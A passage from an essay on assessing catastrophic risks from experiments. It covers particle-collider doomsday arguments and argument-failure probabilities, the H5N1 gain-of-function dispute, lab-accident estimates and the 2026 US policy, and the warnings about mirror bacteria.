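To find a suitable acceptable-risk limit, Kent looked at the rules for nuclear waste. The UK's radiation protection board wanted operators to keep reducing the risk until it was below one in a million a year for the people most exposed. An accident of this kind might kill about five people. A risk to everyone on Earth with the same expected harm would have a probability of

10<sup>-6</sup> × 5 / (6 × 10<sup>9</sup>) ≈ 10<sup>-15</sup> a year.

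Kent thinks the limit should be well below this, since people are usually more averse to one huge loss than to many small ones. Counting future generations lowers it further. If 10 billion people at a time live for a century each over the billion years the Earth has left, there will be 10<sup>17</sup> future lives, which reduces the limit to 10<sup>-22</sup> a year.

These limits do not account for the experiment's possible benefits. Kent accepts that physics might lead to a discovery that saves many lives, and that the chance of this is not necessarily small compared with 10<sup>-15</sup>. Under the rule that *p* must be below *B*/*L*, a benefit worth 60 lives would justify a total risk of up to one in 100 million. This limit is far looser than Kent's but still stricter than the bound from supernovae. The acceptable risk therefore depends heavily on the value of the physics, which the safety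 reviews did not try to estimate.

Some people involved in policy at Brookhaven and CERN discussed a simpler test, which would accept an artificial risk if it were smaller than the natural risk from asteroids. An asteroid impact has roughly a one-in-a-billion chance of wiping out humanity in any year. Kent answered that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that more people die of natural causes. The supernova bound would narrowly fail the asteroid test anyway.

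More practically, Kent wants society to agree on a limit for acceptable risk before anyone proposes a particular experiment, and researchers to find out well in advance whether the experiment can meet it. Otherwise scientists will choose a limit after they have seen the calculated bound, when the machine is ready and a delay is expensive. He also wants people with no stake in the experiment to take part in the debate. He suggested that more theoretical work, perhaps with some cautious preliminary experiments, could have tightened the bounds for RHIC considerably.

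None of the strangelet bounds comes near 10<sup>-15</sup> without favourable assumptions about which collisions count. If Brookhaven had adopted Kent's limit, its decision would have depended on how much it could trust the theoretical arguments.

### What survivors can learn from surviving

In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) found a different weakness in the cosmic-ray argument. People can only observe that their own planet has survived, because a destroyed planet has no observers. We would therefore find ourselves on an intact Earth even if such disasters were common, so its survival is not straightforward evidence that they are rare.

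*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) uses a simple model to show how survivors can underestimate the risk of natural disasters such as huge volcanic eruptions. If a disaster strikes 50 out of 100 planets and observers survive on only 5 of those 50, then 55 planets have observers, and only 5 of them (9 per cent) have a disaster in their past. Observers who relied on their own history would estimate the risk at 9 per cent instead of 50. Nobody survives vacuum decay, so no observer would find it in their past, however common it is.

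Tegmark and Bostrom tried to correct for this by using the date of the Earth's formation, about 9 billion years after the Big Bang. If some process sterilised regions of space at a high rate, few would remain intact for that long, and most observers would live on planets that formed earlier. From a model of when habitable planets form, they concluded with 99.9 per cent confidence that a given place suffers such a disaster less than about once in a billion years. They used the Brookhaven review's estimate that these disasters occur naturally at least a thousand times as often as an accelerator would cause them. This gave an upper bound of 10<sup>-12</sup> a year on the risk from accelerators.

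Kent disputed both steps in a reply, *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*. The date is informative only if the hazard operated before the Earth existed. A strangelet cannot destroy a planet that has not formed yet, so a high rate of strangelet disasters would not make early planets more common among the survivors. The review's own cautious assumptions support a factor of only about ten, not a thousand. The Oxford researchers Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg still quoted 10<sup>-12</sup> in 2008.

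Kent's first objection does not apply to vacuum decay, which would ruin a region whether or not it contained any planets. In a later version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for finding loopholes and use the date of the Earth's formation mainly for this case. At less than one disaster per 1.1 billion years, there would have been at most about a dozen since the Big Bang. The correction therefore makes Hut and Rees's bound roughly twelve times weaker, which hardly matters because the bound was so small to begin with.

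Supernova counts in other galaxies provide the better evidence about strangelets. Dar and colleagues thought that a planet turning rapidly into strange matter might explode like a supernova. If the Moon had exploded this way, probably nobody on Earth would be alive to notice, so the Moon's survival, like our own, is weak evidence that such explosions are rare. Distant stars could explode without harming us, so supernova counts largely avoid this problem.

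### The chance that the argument is wrong

Even a perfect reading of the bounds leaves the possibility of argument failure. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how to include it. Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the statement that the safety argument is sound. A disaster must happen either when the argument is sound or when it is not. The probability of each case is the chance of being in that situation multiplied by the chance of disaster there, and adding the two gives

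*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X*|*A*) *P*(*A*) + *P*(*X*|not *A*) *P*(not *A*).

The vertical bar means "given that". A safety report provides only *P*(*X*|*A*), the chance of disaster if its own reasoning is right.

Suppose that a report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. The reasoning looks solid, so we give it only a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed we still think disaster unlikely, again one in 1,000. Then

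*P*(*X*) = 10<sup>-9</sup> × 0.999 + 10<sup>-3</sup> × 10<sup>-3</sup> ≈ 10<sup>-6</sup>.

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is mistaken, so lowering the reported figure to one in a trillion would barely change the total. Allowing for such mistakes matters only when the reported probability is very small and the stakes are very high. It makes almost no difference to a reported risk of 10 per cent.

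A one-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw may be too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that leading journals get. They divide possible errors into three kinds:

- The theory may be inadequate. The physicist Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew about the heat from radioactivity.
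- The model may leave something out, as the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb did.
- The calculation may contain a slip. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric.

An argument is sound only if all three parts hold. Dar and colleagues' argument needs about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the argument would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of being wrong, far larger than the bound of 2 × 10<sup>-9</sup>.

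Ord and colleagues then applied the formula to the LHC. Suppose that society would accept no more than 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive, the second term of the formula has to satisfy

*P*(*X*|not *A*) *P*(not *A*) ≤ 1,000 / (6.5 × 10<sup>9</sup>) ≈ 1.5 × 10<sup>-7</sup>.

"Probing the Improbable", a paper by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, examines CERN's safety report on the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). If only one safety argument in 10,000 of this quality is seriously wrong, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15 per cent for the risk to be acceptable. The paper considers it overly bold to assume so low a figure without an argument for it. It does not claim that the LHC was too dangerous to run, but it says that the safety report should not be the final word and calls for further work by a group that includes experts from outside physics.

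### Where the second probability would come from

The formula is ordinary probability theory and hard to dispute, but it requires a value for *P*(*X*|not *A*), the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what that value is. In their first example, lowering it from one in 1,000 to one in a million reduces the total risk from one in a million to two in a billion.

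A mistake in an argument for safety is not evidence of danger. If someone found an error in the supernova calculation, a disaster would still require strange matter to be stable and negatively charged, small lumps of it to last, and a collision to make one. Jaffe and colleagues similarly say that assumptions that would invalidate one of their bounds do not make a dangerous strangelet more likely. If the four conditions were independent and each had a one-in-100 chance, the chance of all four would be 10<sup>-8</sup>. A one-in-1,000 chance of a flaw in the supernova argument would then add 10<sup>-11</sup> to the risk, or about 0.06 expected deaths.

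The estimate is much harder to make when the doubtful argument is the theory itself. All four conditions depend on how quarks behave, and physicists cannot calculate this reliably at the density of strange matter. A single mistake in their understanding might make several of the conditions more likely at once. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on risk assessment, argues that rough expert judgements are all anyone has in such cases. That seems right, but it means Ord and colleagues' figure of one in 1,000 is only an illustration.

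The collider debate provides some evidence about how often such arguments fail. Within about six years, critics found that physicists had misread their own bounds and overlooked survivorship bias, and that the correction for this bias was also faulty. Errors are common even when able people know the stakes, but none of these turned out to make a disaster more likely. The record therefore supports a fairly high value for *P*(not *A*), the probability that a safety argument is flawed, and, more weakly, a low value for *P*(*X*|not *A*), the probability of disaster if it is.

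### Dropping a pencil

Ord and colleagues argue that the formula doesn't forbid everything, even if no safety argument is certain. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. But they see no plausible way in which it could, so they consider holding on to the pencil just as likely to cause the disaster, and the two expected losses cancel out.

The risks of acting and not acting cancel out in the pencil example, but not for a collider. Physicists can describe the steps by which running a collider could cause a disaster, but there is no comparable account of how leaving it off could cause one. The possible benefits of physics are the closest thing to a counterweight.

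The formula also applies to Ord and colleagues' own paper, which might be wrong too. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that it is, and that we should take reports at face value. The one-in-a-billion risk then becomes

0.9 × 10<sup>-9</sup> + 0.1 × 10<sup>-6</sup> ≈ 10<sup>-7</sup>.

Even someone who strongly doubts the method should raise the estimate a hundredfold, if they accept the figures in the original example.

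### How separate arguments reduce the doubt

More arguments can reduce the risk of a mistake, though never to zero. If two arguments each have a one-in-1,000 chance of being wrong, and their errors are unrelated, the chance that both are wrong is one in a million. But if there is also a one-in-10,000 chance of a mistake that makes both wrong, that chance rises to about one in 10,000, and adding a third argument with the same weakness will not help.

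Kent notes that the RHIC safety bounds from the Moon and the stars both depend on theoretical assumptions about strangelets, so an error in the theory could weaken both. Giddings and Mangano's safety case for the LHC is better constructed. If quantum theory were entirely wrong about black holes, they would neither decay nor lose their charge, and the Sun's survival already rules out danger from charged ones. Black holes could threaten the Earth only if the theory were wrong about decay but right about the loss of charge. The evidence from white dwarfs covers this odd case and relies mostly on well-tested physics. However, the same two people did all the calculations, so an independent check would still be worthwhile.

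Jaffe and colleagues object to the search for worst cases in general. They say no limit is possible if critics may assume arbitrarily bad physics, and that the laws of nature are unlikely to break down in conditions only slightly different from those already explored. Other accelerators had already collided individual particles at higher energies than RHIC would. This is a good reason to think the risk is extremely small. But *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* points out that it cannot justify a figure such as Mangano's 10<sup>-40</sup>, because even a one-in-a-trillion chance of a relevant mistake could matter far more than the figure itself.

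Evidence that does not depend on our survival is especially valuable. Positive strangelets would be harmless and much easier to make than negative ones. Earlier experiments at Brookhaven and CERN looked for both kinds and found none in up to about a billion collisions. These searches were far too small to give a decisive bound for RHIC, but they tested the same theory without putting anyone at risk. Ord and colleagues recommend this kind of check, where scientists look for smaller, more common events that a theory of the disaster also predicts.

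### Opposed teams

Most of the people who reviewed the colliders' safety had ties to the laboratories that ran them. Brookhaven's director chose the four members of his committee, and one of them, Wilczek, had already said in print that a disaster was not plausible. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* adds that a delay at RHIC could have given CERN an advantage. Dar, De Rújula, Heinz and Mangano all worked in CERN's theory division. The reviewers knew more about the physics than almost anyone else, but their institutions wanted the machines to run, and people who expect a particular answer may stop checking once they reach it.

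Ord and colleagues suggest splitting the risk assessment between two teams, an idea they take from the physicist Francesco Calogero. A "blue" team makes the most objective assessment it can, while a "red" team tries to show that the experiment is dangerous. Each then criticises the other's work, and both revise their models and estimates over several rounds. Ord and colleagues believe that methods like this, together with independent repetition of the calculations, could often cut the chance of error by several orders of magnitude. They have not measured this reduction, and two teams of physicists trained in the same theory might still share its mistakes.

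Kent acted alone as an unofficial red team, although he too received some support from CERN. His objections improved the Brookhaven review, but only after the US government had relied on the first version. A formal red team could have improved it before the decision. Physicists have at least begun to analyze the safety of one proposed collider well before it could be built. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, studied a 100 TeV collider, which would have about seven times the LHC's energy. They recalculated how many black holes the Earth would trap, considered new ways in which nature might make them, and ruled out the production of stable charged ones.

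## Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

Gain-of-function research consists of experiments that give an organism new or stronger properties. Most of it is uncontroversial, such as putting the insulin gene into bacteria. The disputed experiments make a pathogen more transmissible or more virulent. The physicists at Brookhaven did not want to make a dangerous strangelet, but a virologist who wants to know whether a virus could start spreading between people may need to make one that can in order to get a clear answer.

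The argument over this work began with H5N1, a bird flu virus. In the early 2000s it killed more than 60 per cent of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Two laboratories tried to learn which genetic changes would let it spread among mammals, so that health agencies could watch for the same changes in wild viruses, according to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*. Ron Fouchier led one team at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the universities of Wisconsin–Madison and Tokyo. By 2011 both had made altered viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, the animals whose influenza most resembles ours. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* reports that NIH, which had written the recombinant DNA guidelines, paid for both studies through a single grant.

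### Whether to publish the results

Fouchier described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011 and sent a paper to *Science*. Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a committee that advises the US government, feared that the papers would help someone build a weapon. It recommended that the journals print the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* describes this less precisely, as a recommendation not to publish.

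Surveillance laboratories needed to know which genetic changes to look for, but a weapon-maker would want the same list. One proposed compromise was to send the full papers only to scientists who needed them, but nobody had a system for choosing those scientists or stopping them from sharing the details. Editors, reviewers and colleagues had already seen much of the material. Fouchier's talk had also made public that the experiment could succeed, which might encourage an imitator more than any other fact.

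In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions of both papers and changed its mind, unanimously on Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. Fouchier's revised paper made clear that none of the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had died. The Dutch government made Fouchier obtain an export licence before sending his paper abroad. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

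The board's first position was defensible, but it came too late to help much. Once a result exists, censors have to stop everyone who knows it from sharing it, and the laboratory still has the virus. It is much easier to ask before the experiment whether the result would be fit to publish, when the funder can still refuse to fund the work.

### Two pauses

In January 2012 an international group of influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause on experiments that might make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* says the pause lasted more than eight months, but the researchers did not lift it until January 2013. Like the recombinant DNA moratorium of 1974, it was voluntary and widely observed. But it came after Fouchier and Kawaoka had already done such experiments, whereas the biologists of 1974 stopped before doing the ones they feared.

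The pause resolved little. Later in 2013, 22 virologists wrote to *Science* and *Nature* that they were interested in making another bird flu, H7N9, spread through the air between mammals. In *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, Klotz and Sylvester (2014) complained that there were no international rules on whether such a project should go ahead.

A series of accidents led to the second pause. In the summer of 2014, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, were possibly exposed to live anthrax. The agency also admitted that one of its laboratories had sent out a sample of ordinary bird flu contaminated with H5N1, and someone found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. In October the White House stopped new funding for gain-of-function work on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause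 SARS and MERS, and asked researchers with existing grants to stop voluntarily. NIH halted about 20 projects, then exempted roughly half of them.

The funding pause lasted until December 2017. It was better than the first pause because the government used the time to commission a study of the risks and benefits.

### Expected deaths per laboratory-year

The colliders' critics had no accidents to count. Virologists do, and in 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Tom Inglesby used the record to estimate how many deaths a laboratory should expect to cause in a year of such work. They considered laboratories at biosafety level 3 (BSL-3), one step below the strictest containment. Their estimate has three factors:

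expected deaths = *i* × *s* × *D*,

where *i* is the chance that someone in the laboratory is infected during the year, *s* is the chance that this infection starts a pandemic and *D* is the number of people the pandemic would kill.

They estimated *i* from reports by American laboratories that handle dangerous agents, which recorded four infections in about 2,044 BSL-3 laboratory-years, or 0.2 per cent per laboratory per year. Records from NIH's infectious-disease institute gave a second figure of about 1 per cent a year for each full-time worker. They took a range of 5 to 60 per cent for *s* from models of how outbreaks grow. They set *D* at 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths. If a third of the world's 7 billion people were infected, the lower figure would mean that about one patient in a thousand died, and the upper figure that 60 per cent did, as among the known human cases of H5N1.

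| Step | Per laboratory-year | Per worker-year |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an infection | 0.2% | 1% |
| Chance that it starts a pandemic | 5–60% | 5–60% |
| Chance of a pandemic | 0.01–0.1% | 0.05–0.6% |
| Deaths in the pandemic | 2 million–1.4 billion | 2 million–1.4 billion |
| Expected deaths | 200–1.4 million | 1,000–8.4 million |

*Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis, quotes the lower ends of the ranges in the last row as 2,000 and 10,000. Those figures result only if the higher probability of a pandemic is used for both ends of each range. Correcting them does not help defenders of the research much, since a laboratory expected to cause 200 deaths a year would still need a very strong justification.

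Fouchier replied in 2015 using the same data, but argued that they did not apply to his laboratory, which had stronger barriers than an ordinary BSL-3 laboratory, vaccinated its staff against H5N1 and had plans to treat and isolate anyone who was exposed. After allowing for these precautions, he calculated that his work would start a pandemic once in 33 billion years. That is a probability of about 3 × 10<sup>-11</sup> a year, between 3 million and 30 million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate.

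Almost all of the gap comes from how much credit each safeguard gets, and from whether the safeguards fail independently. Six or seven precautions that each let through one accident in ten would together lower the risk several million times, provided that nothing makes them fail together. A careless manager, a worker who hides a fever or a vaccine that doesn't match the altered strain could weaken several at once. Suppose there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the safeguards share such a weakness, and that the laboratory is then no safer than Lipsitch and Inglesby's best case. The formula for argument failure gives

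10<sup>-3</sup> × 10<sup>-4</sup> = 10<sup>-7</sup> a year,

which is more than 3,000 times Fouchier's figure. No laboratory's record could confirm a figure like his. Even 1,000 laboratory-years without an infection would only put the chance of one below about 0.3 per cent a year, by the 3/*n* rule.

Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures also have weaknesses. Four infections are a small sample, and they came from many laboratories working with many different organisms. A virus that spreads between ferrets might not spread well between people. The 60 per cent death rate is probably too high, because mild cases of H5N1 often go unnoticed, and a virus may become less deadly as it adapts to a new host. Fouchier was right that a well-run influenza laboratory should do better than average.

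### What the accident record shows

American laboratories filed 639 reports of possible releases between 2004 and 2010, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*. Eleven of these involved infected workers. Nobody died or passed the infection on, but most of the infections were bacterial and of kinds that seldom spread between people. They are therefore better evidence of how often workers get infected than of what would happen if a worker caught an altered influenza virus.

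The record is worse for organisms that spread. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* cites more than 50 documented exposures to dangerous pathogens between 1975 and 2016. They include a smallpox outbreak linked to the University of Birmingham in the late 1970s, and SARS infections linked to laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004. In total, these exposures caused a modest number of deaths. The return of an influenza strain in 1977 may be a larger example, because the strain was so similar to those from the 1950s that many virologists suspect it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. Whether the Covid-19 pandemic began with a research accident or with infected animals is still disputed, but the estimates here don't depend on the answer.

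Small risks also add up across laboratories. In 2017, fourteen laboratories were working on bird flu viruses altered to spread through the air between mammals. At Lipsitch and Inglesby's rates, the fourteen together would have had between a 1.4 and a 13 per cent chance of starting a pandemic in ten years. At Fouchier's rate, the chance would be about four in a billion. A decade of this work without an accident could still leave it unclear which estimate was closer to the truth.

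### The Gryphon study

The government hired Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, for its risk-benefit study, and the firm produced a report of more than 1,000 pages. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* uses that report to put the annual chance that an accident in this kind of American research would start a global pandemic at between 0.002 and 0.1 per cent. Gryphon thought that an outbreak of unaltered influenza from a laboratory might kill between 4 million and 80 million people. Multiplying the two low figures, and then the two high ones, gives an expected 80 to 80,000 deaths a year.

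These figures cover all the relevant American laboratories together, so they are less alarming than Lipsitch and Inglesby's. But even the lowest of Gryphon's probabilities is over 600,000 times Fouchier's, though his was for one laboratory. An altered strain might also kill more people than an unaltered one.

Gryphon considered deliberate misuse about as serious as accidents, which doubles the risk. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* assumes that only a quarter of the research takes place in the United States, which multiplies the total by four and gives a worldwide chance of 0.016 to 0.8 per cent a year. At the upper end, that is one pandemic every 125 years. The last step assumes that foreign laboratories are as safe as American ones, which nobody has shown. The estimate of misuse is even less certain, because it depends on what a few unknown people might want to do.

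After receiving Gryphon's report, the biosecurity board advised in 2016 that only a small part of gain-of-function research was risky enough to need extra oversight. That judgment seems right, but it leaves open what should happen to that research.

### What the research might save

The main arguments for the ferret experiments are that they help with surveillance and vaccines. If health agencies know which changes make H5N1 transmissible, they can cull infected poultry and start making a vaccine sooner. All the mutations in Fouchier's virus already existed in natural strains, though no single strain had them all, so natural strains might have been evolving toward the same result. If so, the experiment gave warning of a real danger.

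Critics reply that the warning is less valuable than it seems. *A Plea for Caution*, written during the first dispute, says the altered virus would bring a limited benefit only if an unlikely event occurred, but would do enormous harm if a more likely one did. It adds that the first wave of a pandemic could kill millions even with a vaccine available. The paper recommends confining the work to a few laboratories with the strictest containment.

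Some invented figures show how close the balance could be. Suppose that wild H5N1 has a 1 per cent chance each year of starting a pandemic that kills 10 million people, and that the knowledge from these experiments would cut the toll by 1 per cent. The research then saves

0.01 × 10,000,000 × 0.01 = 1,000

expected lives a year. That is well above Gryphon's low figure of 80 deaths and far below its high figure of 80,000. People who agree about everything else can therefore disagree about the experiments because they hold different views about how much an early warning would help.

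Safer research may provide some of the benefits of a dangerous experiment, and only the remaining benefits count in the experiment's favour. In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) take this condition from the Nuremberg Code, the rules for medical experiments drawn up after the Second World War. They interpret the Code as requiring that an experiment that puts lives at risk offer benefits that outweigh the risk and that no safer method can provide. Safer methods include studying single viral proteins, comparing strains from past outbreaks, and working on vaccines that protect against many strains. If the ferret experiments would save 1,000 lives but safer methods would save 800 of them, only the other 200 count as a benefit of the experiments.

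Many virologists respond that studying single proteins does not show how a whole virus behaves in a living animal. They may be right about the question Fouchier and Kawaoka asked, but that does not show that the answer was needed to protect public health. Defenders of the research have been better at listing possible uses for its results than at measuring how many lives those results saved.

### Reviews that nobody could read

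When the funding pause ended in December 2017, the Department of Health and Human Services began reviewing proposed projects expected to create an enhanced "potential pandemic pathogen", one likely to spread widely and kill many people. The funding agency, usually part of NIH, decided which proposals met this description and sent them to a panel of federal officials, who assessed whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method would work. Surveillance and vaccine development were largely exempt.

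As far as anyone outside the government could tell, the panel reviewed only three projects in its first few years. The first two were Kawaoka's and Fouchier's. The panel approved both in 2018, but the public found out only in February 2019, when *Science* reported it. The department did not name the panel's members or publish their reasons, arguing that the proposals contained confidential information. Lipsitch and Inglesby protested that the government was funding dangerous work without explaining why it thought the work was safe enough.

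Three referrals could mean that very few projects were dangerous, or that NIH seldom looked for the ones that were. Outsiders could not tell which, because NIH did not publish the cases it decided not to refer. NIH also had the same conflict of interest as in the 1970s. Publishing a summary of each decision, with the sensitive details removed, would have taken little effort and answered much of the criticism. Even the local biosafety committees that grew out of Asilomar, which had outside members, were more open.

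### From the 2024 policy to the 2026 ban

In May 2024 the White House published a broader policy, due to take effect a year later. It covered many more organisms and types of experiment, and NIH told researchers they would have to judge for themselves whether their projects fell under it. COGR, an association of research universities, warned that the reviews would place substantial new burdens on scientists and their institutions.

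On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order against "dangerous gain-of-function research". The University of Minnesota's *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)* explains that the order called for the policy to be revised or replaced within 120 days. Two days after the order, NIH announced its first steps in its *Implementation Update* (2025) and stopped taking applications for such work. In June, NIH began to end or suspend existing projects and refused to consider exceptions.

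The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), was due in early September 2025. It is dated 20 July 2026 and was released on 28 July, more than ten months late. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the policy the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research.

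The policy divides the work into two classes. Federal agencies may not fund an experiment that has a "substantial risk" of producing any of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible, helping it resist drugs or vaccines, letting it infect new hosts, and bringing back an extinct pathogen. Agencies may fund an experiment that has only the "potential" for such an outcome, but a new review body must first confirm that it does not belong in the banned class. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long opposed this research, welcomes the policy and writes in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that it rules out experiments like those of Fouchier and Kawaoka.

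As of early October 2026, the ban exists, but the review body and detailed guidance are not yet in place. The government has until 18 October to set up the review body. The policy states two different deadlines for agencies to issue the guidance, 180 days in one passage and 120 days in another. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the shorter deadline, which falls on 17 November. Until the guidance and the review body are both in place, every project that NIH has flagged as possibly dangerous stays paused, including any that the new body would allow.

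The new review should be easier to check than the old one. The review body must publish its members' names, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest and report each year on its recommendations. It may also audit up to a quarter of the cases in which researchers declared that their work was not dangerous. The audits matter because researchers still make the first judgement and now have a strong reason to declare their work not dangerous. Penalties for a wrong judgement include the loss of a grant and up to five years without federal money for the life sciences. The funding agencies will set up the body and some of its members will be officials, although the policy calls it an independent third party.

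The policy is much less strict about publication. Journals "could consider" reviewing risky papers more rigorously, and the plans that researchers must file may include warning a publisher before submitting a paper. The main safeguard against dangerous results is now the decision not to fund the experiment, as the H5N1 dispute suggested it should be.

### The cost of a vague line

Much now depends on the difference between a "substantial risk" and a "potential", but the policy gives no number for either. It defines a potential outcome as one that relevant experts would expect with a "non-trivial likelihood". Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, an analysis for lawyers, advises universities to prepare a defensible way of telling the two apart. This is hard because the policy no longer relies on a list of pathogens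 and applies to any organism that can cause harm.

An experiment on how tuberculosis bacteria become resistant to a new drug deliberately looks for resistance, one of the seven listed outcomes. Whether the government bans the project then depends on whether a resistant strain "could result in significant negative societal consequences". Reviewers might disagree about this, because tuberculosis spreads slowly but kills many people. Under a footnote, reviewers should also weigh the benefits of research that contributes to medicines, although the policy treats the banned class as not worth its risks in any circumstances.

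According to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute over new US rules on high-risk pathogen research, the government suspended 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis. Suspending the tuberculosis work seems unlikely to prevent a pandemic, because the disease spreads slowly and is treatable. But it kills more than a million people a year, and if the suspended work would eventually have cut that toll by one in a thousand, each year of delay would mean more than 1,000 additional deaths.

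Scientists on both sides of the debate over this research see this fault in the policy. Lipsitch, who has wanted stricter rules for more than a decade, thinks the policy could be too loose or too strict. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall expects it to scare people away from infectious-disease research in general. Experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) worry that the country will be less ready for the next outbreak. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, an officer of the American Society for Microbiology argues for spending on safer facilities and training instead of a ban.

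Better laboratory buildings would lower the chance of an accident but do little to prevent misuse. For the few experiments meant to make a pandemic virus, the possible toll is so large that a ban is reasonable until someone shows a comparable benefit. The case for stopping tuberculosis work is far weaker. A narrower rule could be based on the properties that make a pandemic possible, especially easy spread between people who have no immunity, and leave most other work to ordinary review.

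The ban also applies only to federally funded research. Universities that receive federal money must report privately funded work of this kind, but the government only encourages institutions without federal funds to follow the same procedures. According to the policy, stopping all such research in the United States would require a new law. One bill, the U.S. Congress' *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board. A Senate committee sent the bill to the full chamber in September 2025.

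## Mirror bacteria, a warning before the technology exists

In a footnote, the American policy of July 2026 also bars federal funding for the "creation of mirror organisms", which nobody yet knows how to make. A mirror organism would be a living thing whose molecules are mirror images of those in all known life. In December 2024 a group of scientists, some of whom had been working towards creating one, asked the world not to do so.

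A left hand and a right hand have the same parts, but a left hand won't fit a right-hand glove however you turn it. Many molecules also come in two mirror-image forms, a property called chirality that Louis Pasteur first demonstrated in 1848. Living things mostly use only one of the two forms. The amino acids in proteins are almost always left-handed, and the sugars in DNA are right-handed. Much of biology depends on molecules fitting together, so reversing a molecule can change what it does. One form of carvone, a chemical in plant oils, smells of spearmint, while its mirror image smells of caraway.

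Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) explain in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that evolution, which works in small steps, could not produce a mirror organism because all these molecules would have to be reversed at once. But if someone built a mirror bacterium and gave it food it could use, it would live and divide like an ordinary one.

### Why it might spread

Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules. Immune cells also cut up an invader's proteins and show the pieces to other immune cells, which helps the body make antibodies. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted this cutting and didn't reliably trigger antibodies. Bacteria regularly enter the body through small injuries in the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy immune system clears them. Adamala and colleagues fear that it would fail to clear mirror bacteria, which could then multiply until they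 killed their host. Scientists know less about the immune defences of plants and insects, but these seem to have similar weaknesses, so one mirror microbe might infect a very wide range of species.

Outside the body, mirror bacteria would have few natural enemies. Most bacteria die young, and viruses called phages kill many of them. A phage needs a bacterium's machinery to copy itself, and it could not use machinery of the opposite handedness. Worms and plankton might swallow mirror bacteria without being able to digest them. Most antibiotics that other microbes release would probably not work against them either.

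A mirror bacterium's main disadvantage would be a shortage of usable food, since much of the food around it would have the wrong handedness. But some nutrients, such as glycerol, have no handedness. Sebastian Oehm, who co-wrote the article, told Zadeh in *The Doomsday Organism* that there are enough of these nutrients to support growth outside a laboratory. The bacteria would grow slowly, but their population would still increase if they divided faster than they died.

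Suppose that an ordinary bacterium in the soil divides once a day, and that phages and predators kill half the population each day. Its numbers stay the same. A mirror bacterium that divides only once every ten days, but never dies, would have

2<sup>365/10</sup> ≈ 10<sup>11</sup>

descendants after a year. At a trillionth of a gram each, they would weigh about a tenth of a gram, and after a second year more than 9,000 tonnes. These figures are invented and leave out starvation, which would slow the growth and might stop it altogether. How dangerous the organism would be therefore depends heavily on how well it could feed in the wild.

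Adamala and colleagues could not rule out that mirror bacteria would cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They thought that even a mirror bacterium that infected fewer species might do irreversible harm.

### How its would-be makers changed their minds

In 2019 a team that included Kate Adamala, a biochemist at the University of Minnesota, won grants of about $4 million to work towards mirror life. The US National Science Foundation, its Chinese counterpart and the European Commission supported research in this direction. Adamala was drawn to the work mainly because she thought that anyone who could build a mirror cell would understand every step needed to make life.

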